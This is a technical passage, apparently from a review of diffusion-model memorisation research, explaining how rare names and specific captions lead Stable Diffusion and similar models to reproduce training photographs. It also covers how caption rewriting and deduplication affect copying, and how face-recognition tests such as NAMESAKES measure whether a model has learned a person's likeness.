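### How a caption can single out one picture

Caption specificity is how far a caption singles out one training image rather than describing many. To see why it matters, consider again a network that minimised the training loss perfectly. Given a noisy picture x′ and a caption c, it would estimate the clean picture as a weighted average:

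estimate(x′, c) = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

wᵢ = exp(−‖x′ − √aₜ · yᵢ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)))

Here y₁ to yₙ are the training pictures with caption c. The weight wᵢ is larger when added noise is more likely to turn yᵢ into x′. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive the equivalent result for a model without captions, where the average covers the whole training set. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, point out that a label or caption limits the average to the training pictures that match it.

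Suppose two one-pixel "pictures" have grey values of 0.2 and 0.8 and the same caption. Near the start of generation, when aₜ is 0.1 and the noisy value is 0.1, the weights are 0.999 and 0.987, and the estimate is 0.50, halfway between the two pictures. With full-sized photographs, such an average is a blur, and the random noise determines which way the picture develops from there. But if only the first picture has the caption, the sum has one term and the estimate is 0.2 whatever the noise, so the caption alone determines the result.

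In real networks, similar captions have similar embeddings, so what a network learns from "a woman in a garden" also affects its output for "a lady among flowers". In practice, a caption is specific when no other picture has a caption much like it.

The way users generate pictures strengthens the effect. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

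ε̂ = ε(x′) + g · [ε(x′, c) − ε(x′)]

Somepalli and colleagues set g to 7.5, a typical value. When a caption leads to one memorised photograph, the difference in brackets tends to be large. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the size of this difference to detect copying, because it is consistently smaller for prompts that produce new pictures. A theoretical study, *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), derives an exact formula for how the prompt's contribution at one step changes the next prediction made without the prompt. The prompt therefore affects later steps even through the prediction made without it.

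### Why a rare name makes a caption specific

The first four words of the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" could appear in many captions. The name probably appears in few others, and those may accompany the same portrait. This would explain why the name alone made Stable Diffusion return the photograph, while "Barack Obama" produced a new picture. Thousands of different photographs have Obama's name in their captions, so no single one dominates the average.

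A caption need not be unique as a whole for this to happen. Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Memory Triggers*, studied what they call word-level duplication, in which captions differ but the same few words keep appearing with the same picture. They took about 70,000 images with "Van Gogh" in the caption from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION collection, and grouped them by CLIP embedding. The largest relevant group had about 3,000 files, most of them with "starry" and "night" in the caption. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 500 images for each of several prompts containing some or all of these words:

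| Prompt | Images close to the painting |
|---|---|
| Only the words "Van Gogh starry night" | 65% |
| A short description of a landscape in his colours | 57% |
| A longer description of a silent city in his style | 41% |
| Robots painting his works during a power cut | 19% |
| A nonsense sentence with "starry night" but no name | 36% |

Naseh and colleagues set the threshold for "close" by hand and measured similarity with CLIP, which may accept a picture in the same style as well as a copy. Still, the nonsense sentence shows that two words can make the model reproduce features of a painting without the painter's name.

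Words point to a picture more strongly when they rarely accompany other pictures. About 52% of LAION captions with both "almond" and "blossoming" belonged to groups showing Van Gogh's work, compared with 2% of captions with "sunflowers". The model produced his almond blossoms without his name in the prompt, but Naseh and colleagues conclude that his sunflowers may need it. These paintings have thousands of copies, so the experiment doesn't test images that appear only once. By the same reasoning, though, a rare name points to a particular person's photograph more strongly than a common one does.

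How much deduplication changes these shares depends on the person. Suppose a name appears in 30 captions, 25 of them attached to copies of one portrait and five to other photographs. Before deduplication, the portrait accounts for 83% of the files with that name. Afterwards, it accounts for one file in six, or 17%. But if all 30 captions belong to copies of the portrait, deduplication leaves a single file, and the portrait still accounts for 100%. The model trains on that pairing of name and picture less often, but the data still contains no other picture with that name.

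Copying seems to depend largely on individual words in the prompt. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* scores each token (a word or part of one) by how much it contributes to copying, and shows examples in which changing the two highest-scoring tokens effectively reduces it.

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) examined how the words have this influence. Stable Diffusion 1.4 always receives 77 text embeddings. If a prompt is shorter, the program fills the remaining places by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP's training optimises only the first marker's embedding, as a summary of the whole caption, and the repeats have almost the same embedding. A short caption therefore reaches the image network as a few words followed by dozens of near-copies of its summary.

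Kim and No tested 458 prompts known to produce copies. When they blanked out the words' own embeddings and kept the caption's summary and its repeats, the output had an average SSCD similarity of 0.42 to the picture that the full prompt produced. When they kept only the words, the similarity was 0.04 and the pictures were incoherent. A rare name seems to act mainly by making the caption's summary distinctive. Previously reported prompts that caused copying all had fewer than 40 tokens, leaving room for more than 30 repeats. Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder doesn't repeat the marker that holds the summary, which is another reason to doubt that deduplication alone explains why that version copies less.

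In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) found that text embeddings scattered widely through the space of possible embeddings can make a model return the same memorised photograph. They obtained these embeddings by optimisation rather than by typing words, but their result means that blocking one caption after training does not remove the photograph from the model.

### Giving every picture its own label

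Gu and colleagues trained two diffusion models on all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, with each image included once. One model was trained on the images alone, and the other was also given a unique number as the label for each image. After up to 12,000 passes through the data, none of the images that the model without labels generated for testing were copies of training images, compared with more than 65% of those from the model with unique labels.

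Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 are unlikely to explain this. Gu and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy only if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A copy of a picture with a near-duplicate would usually fail that test, because the near-duplicate would be almost as close. Most of the counted copies should therefore be of pictures without near-duplicates.

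The labels increased copying because few pictures shared each one, not because they described the pictures. A unique number contains no information about a picture. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 training images, about 10% of the generated images were copies when all the training images had the same label, compared with over 90% when they were randomly assigned to 1,000 labels. Ten random labels led to about as much copying as the ten true ones ("dog", "ship" and so on).

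Kaiser and Kollmann found a related effect without counting copies. They compared a model's error on training images with its error on images it had not trained on:

G = (L_new − L_train) / L_train

A larger G means the network has learned things that apply only to its training images. When they divided CIFAR-10 into more and more classes of similar images, training a new model each time, G rose with the number of classes. The rise was greatest at high noise levels, early in generation, when the noisy picture gives little indication of what it should become. G also rose with longer training and with larger models. They describe text-to-image models, which have a caption for almost every picture, as an extreme case of the same effect, but they tested only models with class labels.

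Gu and colleagues also found that memorisation depends on the model's size and training time. They estimated the largest training set for which at least 90% of a model's output would be copies of training images. This limit rose from about 1,000 images to about 5,000 when they made the network two and a half times as wide. Making the network deeper raised the limit only up to a point. At the original width, the model did not copy a large part of a 5,000-image set even after 40,000 passes.

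Captions had a similar but smaller effect when Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from Imagenette, which has ten categories. With 400 photographs, 22% of the output was copied when every caption was "a picture", and 47% when the caption also named the category. With 2,000 photographs, the figures were 0.06% and 0.21%. Those 2,000 photographs shared only ten captions, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect more than how large it could be with unique captions.

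### Four kinds of caption

Somepalli and colleagues tested more realistic captions, also by fine-tuning on Imagenette. They gave the same photographs four kinds of caption in turn: "An image" for every picture, the name of the category, a description written by the captioning program BLIP, and six random tokens. They measured copying with the similarity score from their duplication tests.

The fixed caption led to the least copying and the BLIP descriptions to the most. Random captions came in between, although they were the most distinctive. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that a distinctive caption is most likely to make a model reproduce a picture when it also describes what the picture shows.

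This seems to conflict with the finding that arbitrary labels work as well as true ones. The results probably differ because the model with numbered labels could learn a new embedding for each label, whereas Somepalli and colleagues at first kept Stable Diffusion's text encoder fixed. The encoder may have placed many strings of random words close together. When they also trained the encoder, copying increased most for the BLIP and random captions.

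The model trained on BLIP descriptions also matched the training photographs much better overall. It scored 17.7 on FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, against 40 to 47 for the others. Some of its higher similarity may therefore come from learning the photographs better in general. This is hard to separate from copying, because copying the training set also improves FID.

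### The same picture with different captions

Distinctive captions thus make copying more likely when each belongs to a different picture, but less likely when they belong to several files of the same picture. Both results follow from the weighted average. A unique caption leaves only one picture in the average, while spreading a picture's training over many captions weakens each link between text and image.

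Somepalli and colleagues tested this on their set of 10,000 LAION images. In two of the models, training used the duplicated pictures five times as often as the rest. One repeated each picture with its original caption. The other varied the wording, drawing on 20 captions that BLIP had written for each picture. They also trained models in which every picture, duplicated or not, had those 20 captions as well as its own, with one chosen at random each time. The similarity scores were:

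| Duplication in the training set | Without the extra captions for every picture | With several captions for every picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Pictures repeated, captions varied | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Pictures and captions repeated | 0.663 | 0.470 |

The two figures of 0.470 are one result, because the two kinds of duplication become the same thing once every picture has several captions.

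The clearest comparison is between the model with repeated captions (0.663) and the one with varied captions (0.576), since they trained on equally many repeats and differed only in the captions. The model with varied captions also scored lower than the one trained without duplicates (0.638). One reason may be that the number of training steps was fixed, so showing some pictures more often meant showing others less often. But that was also true of the model with repeated captions, whose score rose. The table gives no margin of error, so the small rise from 0.638 to 0.663 is less certain than the larger differences.

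Each model was also tested with the kind of captions it had trained on, so a model trained with several captions per picture was prompted mostly with BLIP's captions rather than the originals. A photograph that it could still reproduce from the original caption would count for less in the score.

These small fine-tuning runs each lasted 100,000 steps of 16 images, so they used each picture 160 times on average. Naseh and colleagues also warn that Stable Diffusion may already have trained on these pictures, since they came from its original data, and that fine-tuning on them again could increase memorisation. Most of the copying appeared only during fine-tuning, but earlier training could have made it easier.

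When the training data had no duplicates, the training pictures most similar to the model's output also tended to be simple. Somepalli and colleagues measured simplicity by how evenly a picture's brightness values were spread and how small its file became when compressed. Complexity and similarity had correlations of −0.32 and −0.29, so each measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity. A portrait against a plain studio backdrop would count as fairly simple.

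### Single photographs in large models

Carlini and colleagues tested whether large models memorise images that have no duplicates in the training set by searching among outliers, images unlike anything else in the set. They measured the average distance from each image's CLIP embedding to its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the images with the highest averages. They recovered three of the 500 images they tried to extract from Imagen, all unique in its training data, and none of the 10,000 they tried from Stable Diffusion.

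At Imagen's rate of 0.6%, Stable Diffusion would have reproduced about 60 of its 10,000 outliers, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Imagen also copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity (two billion parameters against 890 million), longer training and smaller training set. The results of the small experiments are consistent with all three explanations. Outsiders can't check the three outliers Imagen reproduced because Google has not published its training data.

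The Stable Diffusion result is only partly reassuring, because the search defined outliers as unusual pictures, whether or not their captions were unusual. An ordinary portrait of an unknown woman resembles thousands of others, so the search would have skipped it even if her name appeared nowhere else in the collection. If the model copied that portrait, it would reproduce her identity as well as the photograph, and the search did not measure how often this happens.

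Webster offers evidence on captions at this scale, but only for duplicated pictures. For each group of duplicates in LAION-2B, Webster measured what share of the files had the same caption. This share was markedly higher in groups whose images Stable Diffusion copied exactly than in groups drawn at random from the two million most duplicated images. This fits the fine-tuning results and the comparison in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied heavily duplicated pictures only when their captions were alike. But the captions were not assigned at random, and pictures that many websites copy together with their text may differ in other ways, for example by being simple product images or logos.

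### Do captions matter more than copies?

Somepalli and colleagues argue that the number of copies explains little of the copying they observed, and their fine-tuning results support this. Adding captions lowered the copying score by about 0.2, while adding duplicates with the same caption raised it by only 0.025. Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their experiment, unique labels alone raised copying from zero to over 65%, with no added duplicates.

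In both cases, though, the model made many passes over a small set, which has much of the same effect as duplicating each picture. Each LAION picture was used 160 times in fine-tuning, and each CIFAR-10 picture 12,000 times. The last stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training used each file about three times, so a picture would have needed around 55 copies to match the LAION figure and more than 4,000 to match the CIFAR-10 one. Even these counts are too low, since a larger training set delays memorisation.

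The claim is therefore much weaker for models trained on web-scale data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 outliers, although many probably had distinctive captions, which suggests that such a caption is not enough. Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues did extract were heavily duplicated, but their search favoured such pictures. In the Stable Diffusion 3 test, removing near-duplicates cut potential copies fivefold.

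Copying most plausibly depends on both how often training repeats a particular pairing of text and picture and how few other pictures share that text. Stable Diffusion seems to need many copies of a photograph to reproduce it, and the captions then help determine which of the heavily copied photographs it reproduces. A larger model trained for longer needs fewer copies, and Imagen occasionally reproduced a picture that appeared only once in its training data. Kim and No note that researchers have not yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so it is uncertain how often these models reproduce a picture that appears only once.

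### Rewriting the captions

If repeatedly pairing a picture with the same text causes the copying, a developer can break up the pairing by varying the text. Of the methods Somepalli and colleagues tried during training, giving each picture several captions worked best by far. With no duplicates, it lowered the score from 0.638 to 0.420, compared with 0.560 for adding noise to the text embedding and 0.565 for sometimes replacing the caption with random words. Training used each picture 160 times, so with 21 captions each pairing came up only seven or eight times. The generated images matched their prompts almost as well as before.

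Random words can also help after training, when a service adds them to a user's prompt. In the model with repeated pictures and captions, this lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.555. Somepalli and colleagues inserted four unrelated words into the Lotz caption, one of them between "Graham" and "Lotz". But the photograph remains in the model, and anyone who runs an open model can leave out the extra words.

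Another approach is to make each caption more general instead of adding captions. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces a score for how general a caption is and uses a language model to make captions less specific. It also blends each training image and its caption with another image and caption. *LoyalDiffusion* (2024) reports that this combination significantly reduces copying, but how much of the reduction comes from the captions is unclear. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* proposes object-based captions, which also give each picture several texts instead of one.

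Replacing each caption with a single better one could make copying worse. In the Imagenette experiment, one accurate description per photograph led to more copying than a category name did. Many developers now train on long captions written by a program. A caption that lists a woman's clothes, her pose and the objects behind her may fit only one picture in the collection. But few users would type such a long description, so it's hard to predict how much copying these captions would cause in ordinary use.

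Rewriting captions could be most useful for the pictures that deduplication handles badly, such as crops and templates. Somepalli and colleagues suggest using a low similarity threshold to choose which pictures get new captions, instead of removing them all. A false match would then lead only to some unnecessary captioning. This would also take much less work than writing 20 captions for every image in LAION-2B, a total of 46 billion captions.

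Deduplication is still necessary when pictures are given new captions. With several captions per picture, the score was higher with duplicates (0.470) than without (0.420). New captions offer the least certain protection when a photograph has only one file and its caption contains a rare name. A captioning program that can't identify the woman in a portrait will describe her hair and her jacket, so the 20 new captions would omit her name and only the original would include it. The model would train on the name and the portrait together about a twenty-first as often, but the name would still appear only with that photograph. Deleting the name from the original caption too would break the link, but that protects the person more than the photograph.

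## How can one tell whether a model has learned a person's face?

To test whether a model can produce someone's likeness, researchers usually prompt it with the person's name and use face-recognition software to compare the generated faces with a real photograph. The comparison is imperfect because the software makes more errors for some groups of people than for others, and because an invented face can resemble a real person by chance.

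### Why copy tests miss a likeness

The pixel distance between two pictures of the same person becomes large as soon as the person turns their head or stands in front of a different wall, so Stable Diffusion's recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count as a copy.

SSCD also keeps different photographs of the same person apart. Pizzi and colleagues added a term to its training loss that spreads out pictures from different originals:

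−(1/N) · Σ log( min ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ )

Here zᵢ is the embedding of picture i, and the minimum is taken over pictures in the same batch that come from other originals. The logarithm makes the penalty steepest when the nearest neighbour is very close, so training pushes lookalikes apart the most, such as two photographs of an actor in the same suit. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024), on a smaller copy-detection network, also treats pictures taken from another camera angle as lookalikes to keep apart from true copies.

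A low SSCD score therefore shows only that a generated picture is not a copy. If the model gives a person a new pose, age or setting, the score will usually be low even if the likeness is very good.

### Comparing faces instead of pictures

A face-recognition program first finds the face in a picture and locates points such as the corners of the eyes. It then rotates and scales the face so that these points lie in standard positions, which removes most of the background. A network turns the aligned face into an embedding, often of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on many people, with several photographs of each, so that photographs of the same person have similar embeddings despite differences in pose, lighting and age. Face similarity is the cosine similarity between two of these embeddings.

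Suppose a model has trained on a studio portrait of an actor and now generates a picture of him ten years older, at a desk in a garden. To keep the arithmetic short, give each face embedding only three numbers: (3, 4, 0) for the portrait and (4, 0, 3) for the generated face. Both have length 5, so their similarity is (3·4 + 4·0 + 0·3)/25, or 0.48. The three tests might then give these results:

| Test | Result | Cut-off | Conclusion |
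|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 0.34 | Copy if at most 0.15 | Not a copy |
| SSCD similarity | 0.12 | Possible copy if above 0.5 | Not a copy |
| Face similarity | 0.48 | Same person if above 0.46 | Same person |

A model can reproduce a person's face without copying a photo of them. The opposite can also happen, for example when a model copies a full-length photograph almost exactly but smears the small face.

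### Where to set the cut-off for a face

The cut-off of 0.46 comes from Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, a study of how many training pictures a model needs to imitate a person or an art style. They collected photographs of celebrities from a search engine, checked them by hand and measured the average similarity between faces. The lowest average for photographs of the same person was 0.56, and the highest for photographs of different people was 0.36. Any value between these would have separated the two groups without error, and they chose the midpoint.

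The gap may be less clear for ordinary photographs. For each celebrity, a program took the first hundred search results and picked the set of faces most similar to one another, so it probably excluded unusual photographs of the person before anyone measured the similarities. Averages also don't show individual pairs that fall on the wrong side of the gap.

Verma and colleagues used a threshold of 0.46 to sort real photographs, which may be too strict for generated ones. When Stable Diffusion 1.1 generated celebrities from their names, the highest average similarity to a celebrity's training photographs was only about 0.5, and people with very few training photographs scored close to 0. The scores agreed well with human judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between face similarity and the ratings 15 participants gave to 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities. A score of 0.3 may therefore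 indicate a fair likeness in a generated picture, although between two good photographs it would suggest different people.

The score also depends on which real photographs a tester chooses. Samuel L. Jackson's training pictures show him at different ages, with and without hair or a beard, but Stable Diffusion generated him only as a bald, middle-aged man with little or no beard. Comparing those faces with all his photographs would understate the likeness. Verma and colleagues therefore used only the ten training photographs most similar to the generated faces, which slightly favours people with many photographs.

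### Resemblance by chance

A large search produces many false matches between faces, as it does with whole pictures. Operators of face-recognition systems often set the cut-off by the false match rate, which is how often the program accepts two different people as the same person. At a rate of 0.1%, a generated face compared with 70,000 strangers would falsely match about 70 of them.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, found misleading matches to real photographs in collections of generated faces that researchers use to train face-recognition systems. One collection, CemiFace, came from a generator that had not used FFHQ, a set of 70,000 real face photographs. The researchers compared each generated face with its closest FFHQ face, using a cut-off for matches set at a false match rate of 0.1%. With one recognition network, 1.2% of the generated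 faces had a match, compared with 84.4% with another and 98.5% with a third. They call such matches "phantom leakage" because the generator cannot have learned those faces from photographs it never used.

To correct for chance, they measured how closely real people resemble one another. For each generated face they found the most similar real face, and for each real face the most similar face of a different person. Their score is

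100 × P(a generated face's highest similarity exceeds a real face's highest similarity)

where P is the probability for a randomly chosen face of each kind. A score of 50 means that generated faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. Higher scores suggest that the generator has reproduced identities from the real collection. By this measure, CemiFace did reproduce identities from photographs used to make it. But the score describes a whole collection and cannot show whether one particular person's face is in it.

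People can also check the closest matches by eye. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every generated face in six collections with every face in the generator's training data, then looked through the 1,500 closest pairs for each collection. Some generated pictures showed a training subject in a new pose or light. Other high-scoring pairs showed young children, whose faces are hard for both software and people to tell apart, or did not convincingly show the same person. The researchers reported only matches that several observers unanimously agreed on, which reduces false matches but takes much more work.

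Testing one named person involves far fewer comparisons, so chance matches should be rarer. However, when a model invents a face to fit the sex and ethnic background that a name suggests, that face will tend to resemble the real person more than a random stranger's would. A test with names therefore needs a control that uses a similar but unfamiliar name.

### NAMESAKES

NAMESAKES, from June 2026, provides such a control. Alper and colleagues wanted a test that needs no photographs, training data or access to the model's internals, so that people could check a model without uploading their own picture. They did use photographs to measure how well the test works.

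They collected 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia, each with a freely licensed photograph, and measured their fame by page views. They sampled evenly across levels of fame, from the singer Shakira to people whose pages had about ten views. They also made an altered version of each name by replacing every part with a similarly spelled name that starts with the same letter. For example, "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster". None of the altered names matched any of about 190,000 names from Wikipedia.

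Each model generated four pictures for every real and every altered name. Let e₁ to e₄ be the embeddings of the four faces and r the embedding of the Wikipedia photograph, all scaled to length 1, so that multiplying two of them gives their cosine similarity. Let ē be the average of the four. Alper and colleagues calculated three numbers:

- **Reference similarity** = (e₁·r + e₂·r + e₃·r + e₄·r) / 4. This is the average face similarity to the real person.
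- **Dispersion** = (‖e₁ − ē‖² + ‖e₂ − ē‖² + ‖e₃ − ē‖² + ‖e₄ − ē‖²) / 4. This is low when the four pictures show the same face.
- **Centroid similarity** = the largest value of ê·ê′ over all other names, where ê is ē scaled to length 1 and ê′ is the same average for another name. This is high when the model gives two names nearly the same face.

For four pictures, dispersion equals ¾ · (1 − p), where p is the average similarity between pairs of the generated faces. Four identical faces give 0, and four faces with no similarity give 0.75. On SDXL, dispersion averaged 0.58 for the altered names, which corresponds to a p of about 0.23. Even those faces were somewhat alike, perhaps because the model tended to generate people of one sex and ethnic background for each name.

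Only the first number requires a real photograph. The test uses the other two, on the assumption that if a model has learned a person's face, it will show that face consistently for the person's name and not for other names. A simple statistical model combines these two numbers, and Alper and colleagues always evaluated it on names they had not used to fit it.

### What the test found

Alper and colleagues tested SDXL, two FLUX.1 models, and SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to generate pictures in fewer steps. In all four, more famous people tended to have higher reference similarity, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53. Fame therefore accounts for only 13% to 28% of the variation in reference similarity.

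The next table gives two measures of how well the test worked. R² is the share of the variation in reference similarity that the test predicted. AUC is the chance that the test rates a random real name as more likely to be learned than a random altered name, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | R² | AUC, all names | AUC, better-known half | AUC, lesser-known half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
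| SDXL | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least-known tenth of names, AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. This suggests that the test wasn't only picking up the odd spelling of altered names, because it should then have separated these names too.

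A likeness is stronger evidence that a model has learned a face than a difference between its pictures for the real name and for an altered one. FLUX.1 dev separated the two with an AUC of 0.89 for better-known people, yet both FLUX models gave the American actress Casey Wilson a generic face, with a reference similarity below 0.07. Both SDXL models scored above 0.37 for her. A model can respond to a name consistently and still show the wrong face. The risk is greater with models such as SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, whose pictures for any one prompt tend to vary less, so low dispersion may not mean that the model has learned anyone's face.

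Some altered names may also be too close to the originals. Verma and colleagues found that "Thandie Newton" and "Thandiwe Newton", two forms of one actress's name, have a similarity of 0.96 in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. If an altered name produces the real person's face, the test will distinguish the two names less well than it should.

Alper and colleagues used a small sample of four pictures per name to limit the computation. Using two instead of four lowered R² from 0.58 to 0.49 for SDXL and from 0.35 to 0.25 for FLUX.1 dev, so using more than four might improve the predictions. The researchers advise against relying on the test alone for any one person.

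### Errors that differ between groups

Face-recognition networks work better for some people than for others. Verma and colleagues compared eight of them on 60 celebrities, ten in each of six groups defined by skin colour and perceived gender. Four of the seven open networks confused different people much more in some groups than in others, and two more often failed to match photographs of the same person. In early experiments, one network, Facenet, had made it seem that Stable Diffusion imitated some groups far better than others. Verma and colleagues chose a network from the open-source project InsightFace, which had smaller differences between groups, though ten people per group is too few to measure those differences precisely.

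Alper and colleagues also used a network from InsightFace and still found large differences. They asked online workers to rate how closely SDXL's pictures of 100 people resembled the real photographs, with nine ratings for each person. The correlation between these ratings and reference similarity was 0.56 overall, but it varied by group:

| Group | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| White | 0.74 |
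| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |

The figure for each group is uncertain because the groups total only 100 people. The raters may also have judged some groups less accurately, so the software may not explain the whole difference. But low face similarity is weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned a face when the face is an Asian woman's than when it is a white man's.

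Face-recognition errors also affect comparisons between groups. On FLUX.1 dev, the NAMESAKES test predicted 44% of the variation in reference similarity for men and 15% for women. Yet it separated real from altered names about equally well for both. Reference similarity is a face-recognition score, so the lower figure for women may come from errors in that score rather than from the test.

### People whom a name does not find

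Everyone in NAMESAKES has a Wikipedia page, and 938 of the 1,269 are white. The results don't show how often a model has learned a private person's face. The least-known tenth are the most like private people, but there are only about 127 of them, and if a model had learned a few of their faces, the group's average would still be close to guessing.

A shared name can also distort a test's result. Alper and colleagues mention Michael Jordan, the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. A model that produces the basketball player would get a low reference similarity if the tester compared its pictures with the researcher. Scores may also be misleading for people who have changed their name or appearance.

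A tester also can't use a name to find someone whose face the model learned without their name, such as a person modeling clothes in a shop's photos who appears when a user asks for a T-shirt. To find that person, the tester would need a photograph of them and some idea of which prompts produce their face.

### Was this person in the training data?

Some researchers instead test whether a model's training data included any picture of a particular person, using other photographs of them. This identity-level test differs from an ordinary membership test, which checks for one specific photograph. A positive result does not by itself show that the model can generate a recognisable likeness.

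Webster, Rabin and colleagues (*This Person (Probably) Exists: Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, 2021) tested whether GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older kind of image generator, had learned particular people's faces. They trained GANs on face photographs without names, and trained a separate recognition network on different photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the GANs' training set. Each GAN then generated about 17,000 faces, and the recognition network assigned each one to one of the 8,631 people, however poor the match. An even spread would give each person about two faces. The stricter version of the test flagged people who got more than 20.

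The results for StyleGAN, the better of the two kinds of GAN in picture quality, depended on how many people it had trained on:

| People in the GAN's training set | Flagged people who were in it | Expected from random guessing | Share of its people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 40.5% | 0.7% | 51.7% |
| 220 | 75.5% | 2.6% | 16.8% |
| 880 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

Each person still had roughly 350 photographs, so the test became weaker because there were more people. But it could still detect people who appeared unusually often in a large crowd. In another experiment, 80 people had 300 photographs each and 2,000 others had 20 each. The test flagged 22.5% of the group of 80, and they made up 56.2% of everyone flagged, compared with 0.9% expected by chance.

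This method could in principle find people without using their names. But the web images used to train a text-to-image model show far more than 880 people, so randomly generated faces would rarely show any particular person. A tester would probably need prompts that make that person more likely to appear.

Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, tested diffusion models, with full access to their parameters. They took several photographs of a person, hid parts of the face, added noise and had the model reconstruct each picture. If the model had trained on that person, they expected the errors to be smaller and steadier. They combined the average error μ and its variation σ during reconstruction into a score:

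S = exp(−(μ + σ))

A score of at least 0.5 counted as evidence that the person was in the training data. With eight photographs per person, the test was right 92% of the time for a latent diffusion model (the same general type as Stable Diffusion) trained on LFW, a set of 13,233 face photographs. It was right 78% of the time for the same type of model trained on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs. These models worked without captions, and their training sets were tiny compared with LAION-2B.

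It is also unclear whether the experiment tested recognition of people or of particular photographs. Vora and colleagues write in one place that they divided the photographs at random, so the same person could appear both in the training set and among the photographs kept back. In another, they write that they divided the people, so nobody appeared in both. If they divided the people, all the available photographs of anyone in the training set would have been used for training. The 92% would then show how well the test recognises pictures the model was trained on, not whether it can recognise a person from new ones.

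## Does deduplication make a person's likeness harder to generate?

Deduplication probably makes a person's likeness much harder to generate when nearly all the images of them are copies of one photograph. It probably changes little for someone with hundreds of different photographs, because those photographs remain, and a model can learn from them how the face looks from several angles and in different light. These are only inferences from how deduplication changes the training data. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same image generator with and without duplicates and compares the likenesses it produces.

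### Three people with 400 files each

Suppose a web collection contains 400 files of each of three people, all with the person's name in the caption. A lawyer appears in a single portrait, copied on 400 pages. A novelist appears in 40 publicity photographs, each on ten pages. An actor appears in 400 different photographs. A perfect deduplication program, which finds every copy and makes no false matches, would have this effect:

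| Person | Different photographs | Files before | Files after | Weight of each photograph in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 400 | 1 | Falls by a factor of 400 |
| Novelist | 40 | 400 | 40 | Falls by a factor of 10 |
| Actor | 400 | 400 | 400 | Stays the same |

In the lawyer's files, his name always appears with the same face, suit, bookshelf and tilt of the head. Nothing in the data separates his face from the rest of the picture, and a network that reproduces the whole picture lowers its loss on all 400 files. In the actor's files, learning one backdrop helps with a single photograph, while learning his face helps with all of them, so training favours learning his face over memorising any one photograph.

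Before deduplication, a model like Stable Diffusion might well copy the lawyer's portrait, and with it his likeness, since most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates. Once only one file of the portrait is left, the model is unlikely to reproduce either. The model was already unlikely to copy any particular photograph of the actor, and it can still generate his likeness as easily as before, perhaps slightly more easily. If deduplication shrinks the whole collection by 30% and the number of training steps stays the same, the model trains on each of his photographs about 43% more often.

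A web-scale model would rarely copy one of the novelist's photographs if it had ten files, and even more rarely if it had one. The effect of deduplication on her likeness is harder to predict, because it depends on how much the repeats teach the model about her face. If every file helps equally, she drops from 400 useful files to 40. If repeats add little, the remaining 40 photographs should serve almost as well as the original 400 files.

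Deduplication could also lead a generator to produce new pictures of a person instead of copies of existing ones. If the training data held 1,000 copies of a television presenter's official portrait and 500 other photographs of her, the portrait would make up 67% of her images, and a prompt with her name might return a copy of it. Deduplication would leave one copy of the portrait, or 0.2% of her images, and the same prompt might instead produce a new picture of her.

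### How many pictures does a likeness need?

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the imitation threshold for four models. This threshold is the number of training images of a person above which a model generates a recognisable likeness. The paper is a revised version of the 2024 study that compared generated images of celebrities with their photographs.

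The direct method is to train a model repeatedly, changing only the number of pictures of one person. Finding a threshold between one and 100,000 pictures would take about 17 training runs if each run halved the range, and the researchers estimated the cost at $10 million. They instead compared different people within the same training set. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, whose pictures in LAION-2B ranged in number from zero to about 362,000, for Donald Trump.

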